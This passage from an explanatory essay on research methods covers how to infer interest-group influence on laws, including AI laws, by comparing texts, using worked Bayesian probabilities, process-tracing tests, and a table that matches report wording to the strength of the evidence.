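A lack of shared wording doesn't show that a group had no influence, because the drafters may have paraphrased the group's text.

A group or legislator can also put a subject on the agenda and leave others to write the law. Wilkerson and colleagues give the example of the 1966 US traffic safety law. Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Gaylord Nelson pressed for legislation early on, but by the time it was seriously debated, better-placed senators had taken over, such as Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Commerce Committee. Someone who traced only the final bill and its sponsor could easily miss Ribicoff and Nelson, who had done the most to get the subject discussed.

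Influence is even harder to infer when a proposal is blocked, because there may be no later text to compare. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) points out that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform of agricultural policy. A group may also lobby hard just to prevent something worse. If a trade association asks for no audits, campaigners ask for yearly ones, and the law requires an audit every three years, the association didn't get what it asked for, but it may have spared its members two of every three audits that campaigners wanted.

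### A worked example

Probabilities help to show how much each step of the argument depends on the others. All the numbers here are invented.

Before comparing the texts, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a law's drafters borrowed their definition from an institute's paper. The comparison then turns up a distinctive string of words in both. If the drafters did borrow, the chance of finding the string is 0.5, because they might have reworded it. If they didn't, the chance is only 0.005. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

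P(borrowed, given the string) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.005) = 0.1 / 0.104 ≈ 96%

Now suppose the researcher learns that an older technical standard contains the same string, and that many drafters know the standard. The chance of finding the string without borrowing from the institute rises to 0.1:

P(borrowed, given the string) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

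The texts match as closely as before, but the case for borrowing has gone from very strong to little better than even. If there is a 30% chance that borrowing, where it happened, changed the law's content, the probability that the paper changed the law in this way is:

Without the common source: 0.96 × 0.30 ≈ 29%

With the common source: 0.56 × 0.30 ≈ 17%

Better evidence of borrowing can't raise this probability above 30%, even if the drafters admit to copying. Only evidence about what the law would otherwise have contained could do that. The calculation also leaves out other kinds of influence, such as a conversation that changed the drafters' minds.

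The probability of borrowing also depends on the starting estimate. If the researcher found the law by searching hundreds of bills for a match, a starting estimate of 2% might be more realistic than 20%. The probability of borrowing would then be 67% without the common source and 9% with it.

Several matches in one sentence shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence. In the example without a common source, finding the string is 100 times as likely if the drafters borrowed as if they didn't. Finding three such strings in one sentence isn't a million times as likely, because a drafter who copied the whole sentence from another source would have picked up all three at once. Matches in separate provisions are much better evidence if no known text contains them all.

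### Designs that strengthen the inference

Comparing a law with rival groups' texts shows how much overlap to expect from anyone writing about the subject. Suppose an institute's paper shares eight unusual phrases with a law. If papers by five rival groups share six or seven each, the field probably has a common vocabulary. If they share none, the institute is a much more likely source of the wording.

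*Copied errors* are useful because two drafters are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A wrong date or a reference to a missing section can be better evidence of copying than a page of correct wording, as with the misplaced section number in New York's RAISE Act. The researcher still has to check whether an older text has the same error, since both drafters could have copied it from there.

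*The timing of a text's release* allows a comparison of documents from before and after. Suppose a ministry uses a phrase in one of 40 documents in the year before an institute sends it a paper, and in nine of 40 the year after. Other ministries that didn't get the paper go from one in 40 to two. The phrase became more common everywhere, so the change to explain is seven documents, not eight:

(9 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 7

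The ministry may have had its own reasons to change its language that year, such as a new minister or a summit. A sharp change within days of the paper's arrival would be stronger evidence of the paper's influence than a gradual change over months.

*Process tracing* means examining the evidence within a single case to test explanations of how it came about. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the tests into four kinds by what passing or failing each one shows. The examples in the table apply them to the claim that drafters borrowed a passage from a group's paper.

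| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group met the drafters that spring | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The paper existed before the passage entered the bill | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The bill repeats an error found only in the paper | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file records where each passage came from | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

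Much weak reporting on lobbying treats a meeting or a plausible date as decisive evidence of influence. It is also a mistake to reject a claim because no decisive evidence turned up. Drafters often reword what they take, so in the worked example, failing to find the distinctive string would lower the probability of borrowing only from 20% to about 11%.

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he points to newer work that treats the strength of a test as a matter of degree and allows more than one explanation to be true. This matters for AI laws because an institute may have supplied a definition while a company supplied an exception to it.

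*Cases of known authorship* let a researcher test a method before relying on it. The amended RAISE Act, which New York is known to have copied largely from California, should get a high score. Bills known to have been drafted independently should get low scores. But near-verbatim copying is easy to detect, so a method that passes this test may still miss borrowed ideas that have been reworded.

Testing whether a method detects influence is harder than testing whether it detects copying. Linder and colleagues tested how well text-reuse scores identify similar policies, not influence. The DOCKET study of US federal rules came closer to testing for influence by comparing signs of copied wording with agencies' statements about which comments they accepted, though those statements are an imperfect record of what persuaded the agencies.

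A full test of text matching would need provisions where drafting files or candid interviews already show who changed what. Researchers could then check whether the provisions with high overlap are the ones outsiders changed. They would have to include provisions that outsiders changed without supplying wording, or the test would make text matching look better than it is.

### The debate over measuring influence

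Influence is also hard to measure by methods other than comparing texts. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone can measure lobbying influence, and their results often conflict. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts two major American studies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues for four years and found no consistent relationship between spending on lobbying and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the positions of leading interest groups with policy on about 2,000 questions, and concluded that organised groups have substantial influence. Both findings could be right, because a group can owe its success to its reputation, members or allies rather than to its spending on a particular issue.

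Dür describes three common methods, each with its own bias.

Process tracing tends to understate influence, because researchers rarely find documents for every step and may take a gap in the record as proof that nothing happened. It also lacks an agreed measure of how much influence counts as a lot. In a case Dür discusses, oil companies prevented the EU from creating a compensation fund for oil spill victims, yet the researcher decided the companies hadn't been particularly influential because the questions were technical.

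Asking people who was influential is easier, but it measures reputation. In EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. Groups may exaggerate their success to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential* examined 103 prominent groups and 28 EU legislative proposals passed in 2015 and 2016, and found that officials' views of a group's influence were related to whether they saw it as a policy insider, as well as to what it could contribute. An official's recollection that "everyone used the institute's paper" may therefore partly reflect the institute's standing.

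Researchers call comparing outcomes with what groups wanted *preference attainment*. This method can cover many cases and detect secret lobbying, but it tends to overstate influence, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its efforts. Searching for uptake of a group's wording is a more detailed version of the method. Looking for distinctive wording rules out some coincidences, but it misses groups that got what they wanted without supplying any words.

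The choice of starting point can change the result. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) compared several measures and found that assessments differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the new decision failed. If the current deadline for reporting AI incidents is 20 days, a company wants 60, campaigners want 10, and the new law sets 30, the campaigners appear more successful because 30 is closer to 10 than to 60. Measured from the current deadline, the company appears more successful because the law moved the deadline in the direction it wanted.

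| | Company | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the new deadline and the one they wanted | 30 days | 20 days |
| Change from the current deadline | 10 days in their favour | 10 days against them |

The outcome is closer to the campaigners' request than to the company's, so by distance alone the campaigners did better. But compared with the current deadline, the change went in the company's favor and against the campaigners. Distance also understates the influence of groups that ask for more than they expect to get, since the outcome will always look far from their request.

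Some scholars doubt that researchers should be looking for success in changing policy. Dür cites David Lowery's work on groups that lobby partly to attract new members or satisfy existing ones. A campaign group might publish a model AI bill mainly to show supporters that it is active, in which case a lack of matching bills wouldn't mean the group had failed in its aim. A 2008 review by Lowery and colleagues found hardly any research on how lobbying in the EU affects policy.

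Dür replies that measuring influence is difficult but possible, and no different in principle from answering other questions about cause and effect. If researchers know which way a method is biased, its results are still informative. He recommends combining methods, for example by checking a group's own account against other people's and against the documents. This takes more time, so researchers can usually cover fewer cases, and they still have to decide what to do when the methods disagree.

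That reply seems right for text tracing. A confirmed match can establish where a sentence came from even if nobody can say how much it mattered, and a date can rule out a popular story about a law's origin. Partial evidence misleads mainly when someone overstates it. For instance, the suspicious similarities among the chatbot bills of 2026 justify saying that the bills are similar and searching for a shared draft, but not yet claiming that one company wrote them.

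### Wording that fits the evidence

| Evidence | Wording a report may use |
|---|---|
| The texts share words, and nothing else is known | "The law and the paper both use this phrase." |
| The drafters could have seen the paper, but the wording isn't very unusual | "The phrase may come from the paper." |
| The match is distinctive, and checks of older texts, rival groups and chatbots found no other source | "The drafters probably took the wording from the paper, directly or through another text." |
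| Drafting records or the drafters themselves confirm the source | "The drafters took the definition from the paper." |
| The source is confirmed, the previous draft had a different rule, and no other group is known to have asked for the change | "The paper probably changed what the law requires." |
| Records also show that the drafters would have kept the old rule without the paper | "The paper changed what the law requires." |
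| The search found no match | "The documents compared share no distinctive wording." |
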